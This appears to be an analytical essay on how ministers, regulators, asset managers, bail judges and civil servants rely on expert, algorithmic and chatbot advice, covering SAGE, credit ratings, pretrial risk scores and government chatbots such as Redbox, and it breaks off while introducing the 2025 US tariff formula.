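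Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), accepted that advisers affect policy and asked how they should do so. An "issue advocate" narrows the choice towards one option, while an "honest broker" widens or clarifies the range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values. Hallett's proposal that SAGE should offer ministers a menu of options is close to the honest broker's role. She insists that writing such a menu is not making policy. Romer and Rosenthal's model suggests that this is only partly true, because whoever leaves an option off the menu may change the outcome.

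### Advice that ministers refused

By the summer of 2020, ministers were often acting against scientific advice or without it. On 4 July the government lifted most restrictions in England, although advisers had warned that this was high-risk. In August it paid part of people's bills in restaurants and cafés, under a scheme called Eat Out to Help Out. Rishi Sunak, then the chancellor, had suggested the scheme and Johnson had agreed to it. As the BBC reported, Hallett found that the government devised it "in the absence of any scientific advice".

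In September infections were rising again, and ministers considered a short lockdown known as a circuit breaker. This time Johnson heard conflicting advice. On 20 September he met a group that included dissenting scientists and Anders Tegnell, the epidemiologist behind Sweden's much looser policy. In a paper, the Treasury called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and advised Sunak to "push back strongly". Johnson chose weak restrictions. Cases kept rising, and England went into a second national lockdown on 5 November. The Inquiry thinks an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened that lockdown or perhaps prevented it.

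Competition between advisers can weaken one who previously had sole access to the minister, but it does not guarantee that the minister hears better arguments. The Treasury's paper described the economic damage from a circuit breaker and left out the damage from not having one. As late as October, Johnson was asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". An adviser who makes the present rules look safer than they are changes how strict the minister wants the rules to be. If the rules stand at 20 on the scale of strictness and she comes to believe that 30 would be enough, she will refuse anything above 40, because it would be further from 30 than the present rules are.

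When the government did decide on a second lockdown, it defended the decision with the modellers' work. SPI-M-O had drafted scenarios showing how bad the epidemic could realistically become if ministers took no countermeasures. Ministers cited these scenarios in public, and many people mistook them for forecasts. When events turned out differently, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers.

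SAGE's minutes had been public since the end of May, which made it easier to see when ministers departed from its advice, but they still did so. No rule required the government to follow SAGE or set a formal penalty for refusing, so the scientists' influence depended on ministers' willingness to listen.

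## Credit ratings written into financial rules

Credit rating agencies began with no more formal authority than SAGE had. Companies and governments borrow by selling bonds, which promise the buyer interest and the return of the money on a fixed date. An agency gives its opinion of how likely the borrower is to keep that promise. John Moody started publishing such opinions in 1909 as letter grades, with AAA for the safest bonds. Investors who bought his manuals could ignore the grades. By the end of the century, many banks and funds could not ignore the agencies' grades without breaking a regulation or a contract, although the agencies still had no right to decide what anyone bought.

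### How a regulator came to rely on ratings

American bank supervisors were the first to require credit ratings. In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency told commercial banks to buy only securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade, which now means BBB minus or better. Three years later the New York Stock Exchange began using ratings to calculate how much capital its members needed.

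The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, began using ratings later and somewhat reluctantly. At least fifty broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for their customers and for themselves, failed between 1968 and 1970, and the SEC wanted such firms to hold enough capital to protect their customers' savings. According to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's files, the draft capital rule of December 1972 did not mention ratings. Of the 151 letters the SEC received about the draft, thirteen mentioned rating agencies, and nine of those recommended making the agencies' ratings compulsory. Firms close to the New York Stock Exchange, whose members already had such a rule, were the first to propose this.

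Some SEC staff would have preferred to use market prices. The SEC had just investigated the collapse of Penn Central, a railway company whose debt had a "prime" rating until three weeks before it went bankrupt in 1970. The rating agencies had also recently begun to charge the borrowers they rated, which gave them a reason to rate generously. In September 1973 a senior official said that the staff were "still not certain" about ratings, but two months later the revised proposal included them. The SEC seems to have wanted a method that took little work, and to have copied one that other regulators already used. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an overloaded principal behaves in much the same way.

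The final rule, of June 1975, made broker-dealers count their securities at less than full value when they calculated their capital, though it did not forbid them to hold any particular bond. The reduction, known as a haircut, was smaller for some securities if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated them highly. A firm could owe at most fifteen times its capital. If, to use invented figures, the haircut was 5 per cent on a highly rated bond and 30 per cent on any other, a high rating on $10 million of bonds would add $2.5 million to a firm's capital and let it owe another $37.5 million.

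Newspaper editorials and members of Congress ignored the change. The SEC did not say which agencies it recognised until March 1976, when it named Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and it published no criteria for recognition until Congress required it to in 2006. In his Senate testimony, the economist Lawrence White (2009) described the category of recognised agencies as a barrier to entry. At the end of 2000, the same three agencies were the only ones in it.

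### How the requirement spread

The SEC had meant the term for this one rule. By 2005, when the SEC published *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization*, ratings also served as benchmarks in federal and state laws, other regulators' rules, foreign regulations and private contracts. Money market funds, which many savers treat like bank accounts, had to keep 97 per cent of their securities in the top short-term grade (Partnoy, *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, 2017). Pension funds, cities and universities wrote minimum grades into their investment mandates, which are their instructions to managers on what to buy.

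The international Basel agreements set how much capital banks need in case their loans go bad. Under the standard method in the 2004 version, Basel II, a bank that lent £100 million to a company needed £4 million of capital if the company was rated A and £8 million if it was rated BBB. The requirement depended on the rating even if the bank's own analysts thought an A-rated company and a BBB-rated company were equally safe.

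These rules made downgrades more powerful. A pension fund's mandate might allow only bonds rated A or better. If an agency cuts a bond to BBB, the fund's manager may have to sell it even if she thinks the agency is wrong and the price is already too low. Other funds with the same limit must sell too, and banks that might have bought the bond now need more capital to hold it. The price falls further, and the borrower has to pay more for its next loan, which makes it more likely to default. A downgrade can therefore help bring about what it predicts, as the forecasts of Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle can.

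### A licence or an opinion

In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argues that bond ratings differ from film reviews because regulation has turned ratings into licences. A borrower needs a good rating to sell bonds to investors who could not otherwise buy them, so the agencies can sell ratings even if they contain little information. Partnoy argues that as regulators wrote ratings into more rules after the mid-1970s, the agencies became more profitable and their ratings less informative.

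On the opposing view, agencies are much more like reviewers. Investors know less than borrowers do, an agency narrows the gap, and it stays in business only while people trust it. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* summarises the account of the economic historian Richard Sylla, who considers the 1975 rule a minor detail. He attributes the rise of ratings to the growth of a bond market too large and complex for investors to follow unaided, and credits the agencies' analysts with creating a great deal of value.

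There is some historical evidence for both sides. Moody sold ratings for 27 years before the Comptroller's rule, so some investors must have found them useful. Borrowers also began paying for ratings between 1968 and 1970, several years before the SEC's rule, though by then the banks and the stock exchange already had rules of their own.

A cleaner test became possible in February 2003, when the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). Recognition changed what investors could do with DBRS's ratings under the rules but revealed nothing new about the borrowers. If ratings mattered only as information, bond yields (the returns that investors demand) should hardly have moved. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) found that yields moved in the direction DBRS's ratings implied. A DBRS rating one notch higher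 cut a firm's cost of borrowing by 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on a debt of $100 million.

The effect came mainly from firms that DBRS rated more highly than the other agencies did. The licence argument explains this better than reputation does, since an extra good rating can make a bond eligible under a rule, while an extra bad one often changes nothing. If the SEC's approval had simply made investors think better of DBRS's judgement, its harsh ratings should have mattered as much as its generous ones.

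This result shows that regulation gave ratings a value beyond the information they contained. Partnoy makes a stronger claim, which the result does not establish, that ratings contained hardly any information. He points out that the prices of credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against default, reflect news about a borrower much faster than ratings do. Low-rated bonds do default more often, but he replies that the same would be true of grades produced by anyone who followed market prices and read the news. A professional investor may be able to produce such grades, but a town treasurer with no time to follow the markets could still learn something from a rating, even if it came late and only repeated public information.

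### The failure of 2007 and 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, banks combined thousands of mortgages, many of them to borrowers with poor credit, and sold securities backed by the repayments. The agencies gave many of these securities very high ratings. Whether the securities deserved those ratings depended on how likely the mortgages were to default together. Suppose two mortgages each have a 10 per cent chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the security loses money 1 per cent of the time. If the mortgages always default together, because both depend on house prices, it loses money 10 per cent of the time. Before the crisis, Partnoy had criticised the agencies for using crude models that dealt badly with this problem.

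When the mortgages failed, the agencies cut their ratings sharply, and the downgrades spread the damage. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". It found that investors had relied on ratings "often blindly", but also that some had been obliged to use them. Investors who relied on ratings by choice could have gone back to judging bonds themselves. Those who were obliged to use ratings had to do so even if they doubted them, but a rule that permits a bond seldom forces anyone to buy it, so they could still have done their own analysis and stayed away.

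When investors sued, the rating agencies argued that ratings were only opinions, protected by the constitutional right to free speech. Some American courts had accepted this defence before. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank and others sued over an investment vehicle called Cheyne Finance, and the evidence included an email in which S&P's lead analyst admitted that there was "no science behind" the numbers. The judge, Shira Scheindlin, held that the ratings could count as misrepresentations, but suggested that free speech might protect ratings that had circulated widely enough to become a matter of public concern. Those are probably also the ratings that regulations use most.

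The Cheyne case, in which Partnoy advised the plaintiffs, settled for a reported $225 million. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle with the Justice Department and nineteen states, and Moody's paid $864 million in a similar settlement in 2017. Neither company admitted wrongdoing. An Australian court found S&P liable for misleading AAA ratings, but the American settlements left open when an opinion that others must act on counts as more than an opinion. The same question now arises in data-protection law about automated scores.

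### What Congress removed

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act (2010) told federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their regulations with other standards of creditworthiness. The SEC (2014) removed ratings from the net capital rule, where it had first used them. Bank regulators went further and taught banks to assess credit without relying on ratings. A bank may still consult a rating, but it has to examine other evidence, record what it found and make the final decision itself.

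| Use of ratings | Position by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Capital of US broker-dealers | Ratings removed |
| US banks' choice of bonds | Banks must do their own analysis, and may use ratings as one source |
| Money market funds | Boards judge whether a security has "minimal credit risks" |
| Federal loans for roads and water projects | Investment-grade ratings still required |
| State laws and the Basel rules | Outside the reach of section 939A, with many references left |
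| Private and local investment mandates | Many still set minimum grades |

Reliance therefore fell most where regulators both deleted the reference and made institutions replace it with their own analysis. Elsewhere it fell little, and in places it rose. In 2015 CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, added limits based on the ratings of the three big agencies while it was suing one of them. A survey of corporate cash investment policies found that slightly more companies required AA or AAA ratings in 2012 than in 2009. Moody's shares gained about 355 per cent between the signing of the Act and January 2017, three times as much as the wider American market, although this is only a rough guide to how much people rely on its ratings.

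The two theories explain this persistence differently. If ratings were valuable mainly as licences, removing many of the licences should have hurt the agencies. Partnoy answers that too many licences remained, and that forty years of regulation had left habits that are hard to break. Defenders of the agencies could reply that investors kept using ratings because they were useful. A rating may also be useful without being very informative, because a client who wants to limit a manager's risks needs a simple standard that both can check. When the SEC asked in 2008 about removing ratings from its rules, 79 per cent of respondents opposed it, which fits either theory.

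Another part of the Act showed how hard it had become to do without the agencies. Congress removed an exemption, which made the agencies liable, as other experts are, for false statements in the documents that companies use to sell securities. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings in those documents, and some companies said they could not raise money. On 22 July 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out. The SEC later made this permission permanent, so the agencies escaped liability. Partnoy sees this as proof that the agencies sell licences rather than information, since a firm that sold information would stand behind it. Any forecaster might refuse unlimited liability for being wrong, but few could make a regulator give way within a day of a law being signed.

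### Proxy advisers and their AI replacements

A large asset manager holds shares in thousands of companies, which ask shareholders to vote on directors, pay and other proposals. Proxy advisers, mainly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, recommend how to vote. They have influence mostly because managers delegate to them, as few have time to study every proposal. SEC chair Paul Atkins complained in December 2026 that a few such firms had gained outsized influence over companies in which they own no shares, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

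In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm decided to stop using proxy advisers for its American votes, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan's asset management arm to end use of proxy advisers in US* (2026). It is replacing them with an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ. In a memo that appears in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors*, JPMorgan described itself as the "first major investment firm" to make the change. The memo covered only votes in the United States, so Torrenzano (2026) exaggerated in writing, in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, that JPMorgan had severed all ties with ISS and Glass Lewis. These reports concern a single manager, so they do not show that large asset managers in general have replaced their advisers with AI.

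JPMorgan still takes advice on how to vote. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) explains that Proxy IQ will analyse data from more than 3,000 company meetings and give recommendations to portfolio managers. Those managers have no more time than before to study each vote, and may approve the system's recommendations as readily as they approved those of ISS. The main difference is that JPMorgan can now change how the adviser works.

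JPMorgan could make this change by itself because no rule required it to follow ISS, whereas a money market fund in 2005 could not have replaced Moody's with its own software, however good. Regulators are now making it easier for other managers to rely less on proxy advisers. According to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026), new SEC guidance confirms that managers need not vote on every proposal, and lets index funds abstain or pass the choice to their investors. A manager who casts fewer votes has less need for recommendations, including from an AI.

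## Risk scores given to judges

Bail courts offer a better test of how much people rely on advice than proxy voting does, because nobody knows how a portfolio manager would have voted without a proxy adviser. In many parts of the United States, a judge deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial first receives a risk score calculated by computer, often with a recommendation. Court records contain both the advice and the decision, so researchers can count how often judges override the advice. In a few places, they can also see what judges do without it.

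### What the judge receives

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if the judge releases him. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), uses nine facts about the defendant's age, charges and criminal record. It does not use race or gender. Each fact adds a whole number of points, which the designers chose by analysing about 750,000 records, according to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025). The judge sees one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for new crimes, and a warning flag for violent crime.

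Even with risk scores, somebody must decide how much risk justifies cash bail or detention, and two counties that agree on every score could set different thresholds. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula that reflects the county's resources and tolerance for risk turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, as Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*.

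*Man and Machine*, a review of the research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that most of these tools use long-established statistical methods rather than machine learning. Their accuracy is moderate. In studies of six pretrial tools, a randomly chosen defendant who went on to miss court or reoffend had roughly a 64 to 73 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing would be right half the time. A judge may also know things the tool leaves out, such as signs of mental illness, so she can have good reasons to disagree with it.

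### Kentucky's 2011 law

In June 2011 Kentucky began to require judges to consider a risk score, and recommended that they not set money bail for low- or moderate-risk defendants. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results, and The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. Some of those people would previously have posted bail and been released, so the total number released probably rose by less.

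By the beginning of 2016 more than half of the change had disappeared, and Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Unlike the driver in Oberman's example, Kentucky's judges followed their daily advice less over time. Virginia gives judges risk scores at sentencing, and the effect of those scores also shrank over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review. *Judging Risk*, a study of Virginia's courts, found that judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether to use them.

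Albright investigated why Kentucky's law had changed judges' decisions. Judges could already see the scores before June 2011, and the state went on calculating them in the same way, but the recommendation was new. Decisions not to set money bail became about 50 per cent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, with high-risk cases as the comparison. A recommendation based on the same scores should have made no difference if judges used the system only to learn about defendants. However, some of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the scores until the law made them look. After allowing for that, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases just below the high-risk line.

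Lenient decisions also rose, by about 15 percentage points, for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. Judges could see without a score that these defendants were low-risk. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame. If a judge releases a man on her own judgement and he commits a serious crime, she takes all the blame, but if she followed official advice, some of it falls on the people who designed the system. British ministers used "the science" for similar protection. The study could not observe the judges' motives, but a judge who follows advice for this reason does so because departing from it has become riskier for her, not because she trusts it. This is closer to institutional embedding than to delegation based on trust.

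Whoever writes the recommendation can therefore change decisions without changing anyone's beliefs about the facts. Albright cites Hausman (2024), which found that US immigration officers' release rates halved after their system stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole fall.

A different Kentucky program, for people arrested on low-level charges, achieved a larger change. In a separate paper, Albright (2025) found that release without any money or unsecured bail rose by 50 percentage points among those eligible, more than tripling. An earlier version of that paper, *No Money No Problems* (2022), calls the program "Automatic Release". The two policies covered different defendants, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests how much the effect of advice can depend on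 judges' willingness to take it.

### Judges who overrode the algorithm

Frequent overrides might mean that judges are correcting the algorithm's mistakes. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this using 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that gave the scores, the recommendation, and other details such as the defendant's address. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes.

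Aghion and Tirole would expect people this busy to approve most of what reaches them. The judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations overall. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining. The advice still affected their decisions. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the point on the risk scale where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The score judges saw also rose from 5 to 6 at that point, so the drop reflects both changes.

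Comparing the quality of decisions is more difficult, because a strict judge who releases hardly anyone will see few defendants miss court, even if she chooses badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared her choices with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. But she will have detained some of those 80, and nobody can observe what they would have done if free. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how those defendants would have behaved by looking at judges who released nearly everyone in the same risk group.

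On this comparison, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the average rate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

An administrator could not have identified the good judges by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors in the report, which predict a good deal. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious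 violent crime while on release.

Aghion and Tirole's model does not allow for such judges, because its principal always knows whether she is informed. A judge who has noticed an irrelevant detail may believe she is informed when she isn't, and so take back real authority from the algorithm when she would do better to leave it there.

The judges might also have had aims other than preventing misconduct, although the law did not allow them to pursue any. Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so such aims are less likely to explain the whole gap.

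### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of risk scores in real bail hearings. From 2017 to 2019, a court employee numbered cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history behind them in even-numbered cases, and decided without it in odd-numbered ones. Researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, so they could measure how often the judge's decision matched it even when the judge hadn't seen it.

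In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40 per cent of those in the trial. The judge had a choice between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying a deposit. Their published counts give these rates:

| What the PSA recommended | Judge set cash bail without the printout | Judge set cash bail with the printout |
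|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 25% | 26% |

The printout hardly changed how many people had to pay, but it slightly changed which people. The judge's decisions agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the printout and 75.5 per cent with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. In most of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation and agreed with it, the judge would have made the same decision anyway, so the second figure does not mean that the judge followed the tool in three cases out of four. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but in these counts 70 per cent is the rate of agreement with recommendations the judge had not seen.

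The advice did not measurably improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They had only interim data and offered the results mainly to illustrate their method. The trial may also understate the effect of the scores, because the same judge handled cases with and without printouts and could have applied lessons from one group to the other. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate how judges' biases could change the effect such a trial measures.

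Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that if the county had always followed the PSA's recommendations, it would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did. This seems to contradict the findings from the mid-Atlantic city, where the algorithm did better than most judges, but the two studies examined different tools and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their algorithm could not do worse than the judges by being too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, which were for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge working alone set it in 25 per cent. A county that set a higher threshold for recommending cash bail might have got better advice from the same scores.

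Whether the judge or the PSA does better also depends partly on how people weigh the two kinds of mistake. For missed court dates, the judge is clearly better in the trial data only if an unnecessary demand for cash counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Below that ratio, it is unclear from the data which is better.

The county began printing the scores in all eligible cases on 3 January 2020, without waiting for the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced the change in a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. According to Dane County CJC (2024), the county's justice council, the results came four years later, when Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarised the final report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Like the American cities that adopted letters whose trials had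 failed, the county made the advice routine without knowing whether it helped.

In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the research organisation MDRC found that most changes in release conditions happened before officials had completed the PSA report, so the judges' access to the score could have had only a small effect on the conditions they set.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, even when other information points the other way, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign that judges over-relied on risk scores, though critics of the scores have mostly feared automation bias. They concluded that the effects on bail and sentencing had been modest at most. Good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States, and few follow the same judges for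 long.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. The idea became so popular that business magazines advised managers on how to overcome the aversion. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) pointed out that the idea fits poorly with how much people rely on algorithmic advice in everyday life, and found that people often prefer such advice to a human's. Both findings could be true, since someone may trust an algorithm until they see it fail.

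A bail judge who follows a recommendation to release someone may well hear about it if he commits a crime, but if she follows a recommendation to detain him, nothing can show her that he would have behaved well. This imbalance may have helped to push Kentucky's judges back towards money bail, although Stevenson's figures cannot establish that it did.

Trust also depends on whether the person has, or thinks she has, information of her own. A judge with a detailed report on the defendant can easily find a reason to disagree with the advice, while someone who knows nothing else about the question has only the advice to go on. Fear of blame makes people more likely to follow advice if doing so is safer for their careers. Kentucky's law seems to have made lenient decisions safer for judges in this way, at least for a while.

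People in other professions also struggle to combine advice with private knowledge. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic predictions helped radiologists make more correct decisions, on average, only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. In another, hiring managers who more often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat did no better than chance.

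The bail studies therefore support the claim that a person who makes the final decision keeps control, at least over advice of this kind. Judges often rejected the scores and went back to their old habits when they liked. The studies give much less support to the assumption, behind many laws that require human review, that the reviewer will catch the machine's errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, most overrides seem to have added errors. Telling judges there to defer more would probably have improved their decisions on average, but it would also have stopped the few who knew better than the algorithm from correcting it. In Dane County, telling judges to defer more would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

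### Advice from language models

The judges in these studies received a few numbers and a recommendation. A language model can also supply an argument, which may change how people respond. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, a model from 2024, the same facts that the PSA uses and asked it for a decision and a detailed explanation in each Dane County case. Like the PSA, it recommended unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. No judge saw the model's explanations, so the comparison measured the quality of its advice but not its influence. Much stronger models now exist and might give better advice.

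Earlier research found that explanations can make people more willing to accept advice whether or not it is right, and that people examine reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports an experiment in which 121 adults in Britain and the United States read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The researchers wrote the advice with language models and fitted it to each person's values.

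When asked which chatbot they would consult, participants most often (40 per cent of the time) chose one that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. They rejected all three chatbots as advisers in only 12 per cent of choices, compared with 38 per cent when the chatbot would act on their behalf. This suggests that people see taking advice as safer than delegating, and perhaps accept advice from a chatbot they would not trust to act on it. The tasks were hypothetical and the participants were not professionals, so a judge who has to answer for her decisions might behave quite differently.

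A professional may also find a language model's advice harder to check than a risk score. A court can eventually count how many defendants with a score of 6 missed their hearings. Vardi and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* that for many questions organisations put to language models, no right answer ever becomes available. The model's stated confidence is unreliable, and its explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. Vardi and Sedoc suggest testing whether a recommendation stays the same when the user repeats the question, reorders the options or adds plausible details. A recommendation that changes when the options are reordered deserves little trust, but a stable one could still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

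A judge can override a risk score of 5 because something in the file worries her. If an AI system instead gives her two pages of fluent reasons for release, she may feel that she needs an equally good argument for detention, and a judge with five minutes for each case has little time to write one.

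## Chatbots used by ministers and civil servants

In Dane County, the court recorded both the advice and the judge's decision. When a minister or civil servant consults a chatbot, outsiders seldom learn what the question was or whether the answer changed anything.

Much of the public evidence about ministers' and civil servants' conversations with chatbots comes from AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a 2026 study of Germany, Switzerland and the UK. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group with offices in Germany and Switzerland, read official documents, filed freedom of information requests and ran small tests of language models. It describes its findings as preliminary.

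### What officials ask for

Many government chatbots answer questions from the public, but others help officials research a subject, summarise documents, write drafts and think of ideas. Those used by officials include commercial products, such as ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and governments' own systems, such as Switzerland's GovGPT and Hamburg's LLMoin.

An official who reads a chatbot's three-page summary of a 200-page consultation sees only the facts that the chatbot selected, so summarising is a form of agenda-setting. An official who approves a chatbot's draft on trust may end up delegating decisions to it. The UK's Ministry of Defence allows officials to use approved language models to help draft policy and legislation, according to an April answer by the minister Luke Pollard in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). Officials remain responsible for approving the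 result. Irish departments are stricter about some tasks. Hosford (2026) reported in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* that civil servants there may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers for members of parliament or the media.

Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a pensions law and found its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day using chatbots, particularly Claude, to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot his unsorted ideas and asks it to organise them and add two or three more. He then thinks about the answer and tries again, usually four or five times.

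AlgorithmWatch asked Wildberger's ministry for the prompts he had written as minister. The ministry replied that he had not so far used AI chatbots in that role. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its own minister, Dorothee Bär. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary* of the study, the Chancellery had owed it a reply since January.

Wildberger and his ministry could both be telling the truth if the ministry counts only formal tasks, or only the use of its own systems. But a digital minister's thoughts affect what his ministry does, and AlgorithmWatch doubts that hours spent structuring them could fall outside his job. A ministry's statement that its minister does not use chatbots seems to be weak evidence of whether he does.

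Wildberger says he does not delegate decisions to Claude, because he reconsiders each answer before asking again. Claude may still influence which ideas he considers and how he connects them.

### The rise and withdrawal of Redbox

The UK government's best-known chatbot for its own staff was Redbox, named after the red cases in which ministers carry their papers. It passed officials' questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic through an interface that the government controlled. In the summer of 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, and the Department for Business and Trade says it closed in December.

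The government closed the Redbox chatbot partly because Microsoft had made Copilot Chat freely available to many departments. The Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice made a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT. The government could drop a chatbot with thousands of users within months, which suggests that it did not depend on that product. But departments replaced Redbox with other chatbots, so we can infer little from its closure about whether officials could go back to working without one.

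DBT had already developed its own version of Redbox, which became DBT Assist. It offers tools for particular tasks instead of a blank chat window. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* lists one that checks submissions (the papers in which officials ask ministers for decisions) and another that gathers information about companies. The department was also working on a tool for planning trade negotiations.

Officials choose whether to use these tools. But if managers came to expect every submission to pass the checker, its standard for a good submission would become the department's, and an official who disagreed with it might have to explain why. Optional advice would then have become part of how the department works, perhaps without anyone deciding that it should.

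### What governments record

New Scientist used a freedom of information request to obtain seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT. They are the most detailed public record of a British minister's prompts. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" meant. The government rejected later requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

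Members of Parliament have learned little by asking how the government uses AI. In January 2025 one asked the Cabinet Office what its ministers and officials had used AI for in the past year. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025), was that they had access to a range of technology, including AI tools. In February 2026 another MP asked whether the government kept a register of AI systems. According to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray pointed to a public collection of records on tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". Those records describe the tools, so a department could publish a thorough record of its chatbot without knowing which policies officials had drafted with it.

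Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Seven months earlier, Pollard had told Parliament that those staff could use language models to draft policy. Other departments may keep better records, but the ministry has also withheld information it has. The team behind the Strategic Defence Review refused to name the AI program helping to analyse outside submissions, according to Army Technology's *AI used in UK defence review stays unnamed*, and argued that the name could harm "current and future strategy development".

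Murray said in June 2026 that ministers, their political advisers and officials may use only tools that their department has approved. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport* (2026) includes his answer and adds that the culture department permits a secure version of Gemini for all official duties. Such a rule protects confidential data. It could also make records easier to keep, because officials would no longer ask their questions through separate private accounts. A department would still have to decide to keep and examine those records.

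### Did a chatbot design America's tariffs?

The lack of records makes it hard to settle even a very public suspicion. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on goods from most of the world. Observers worked out that many of the rates came from a simple formula:

*tariff* = ½ × (*US trade deficit with the country* ÷ *US imports from the country*).

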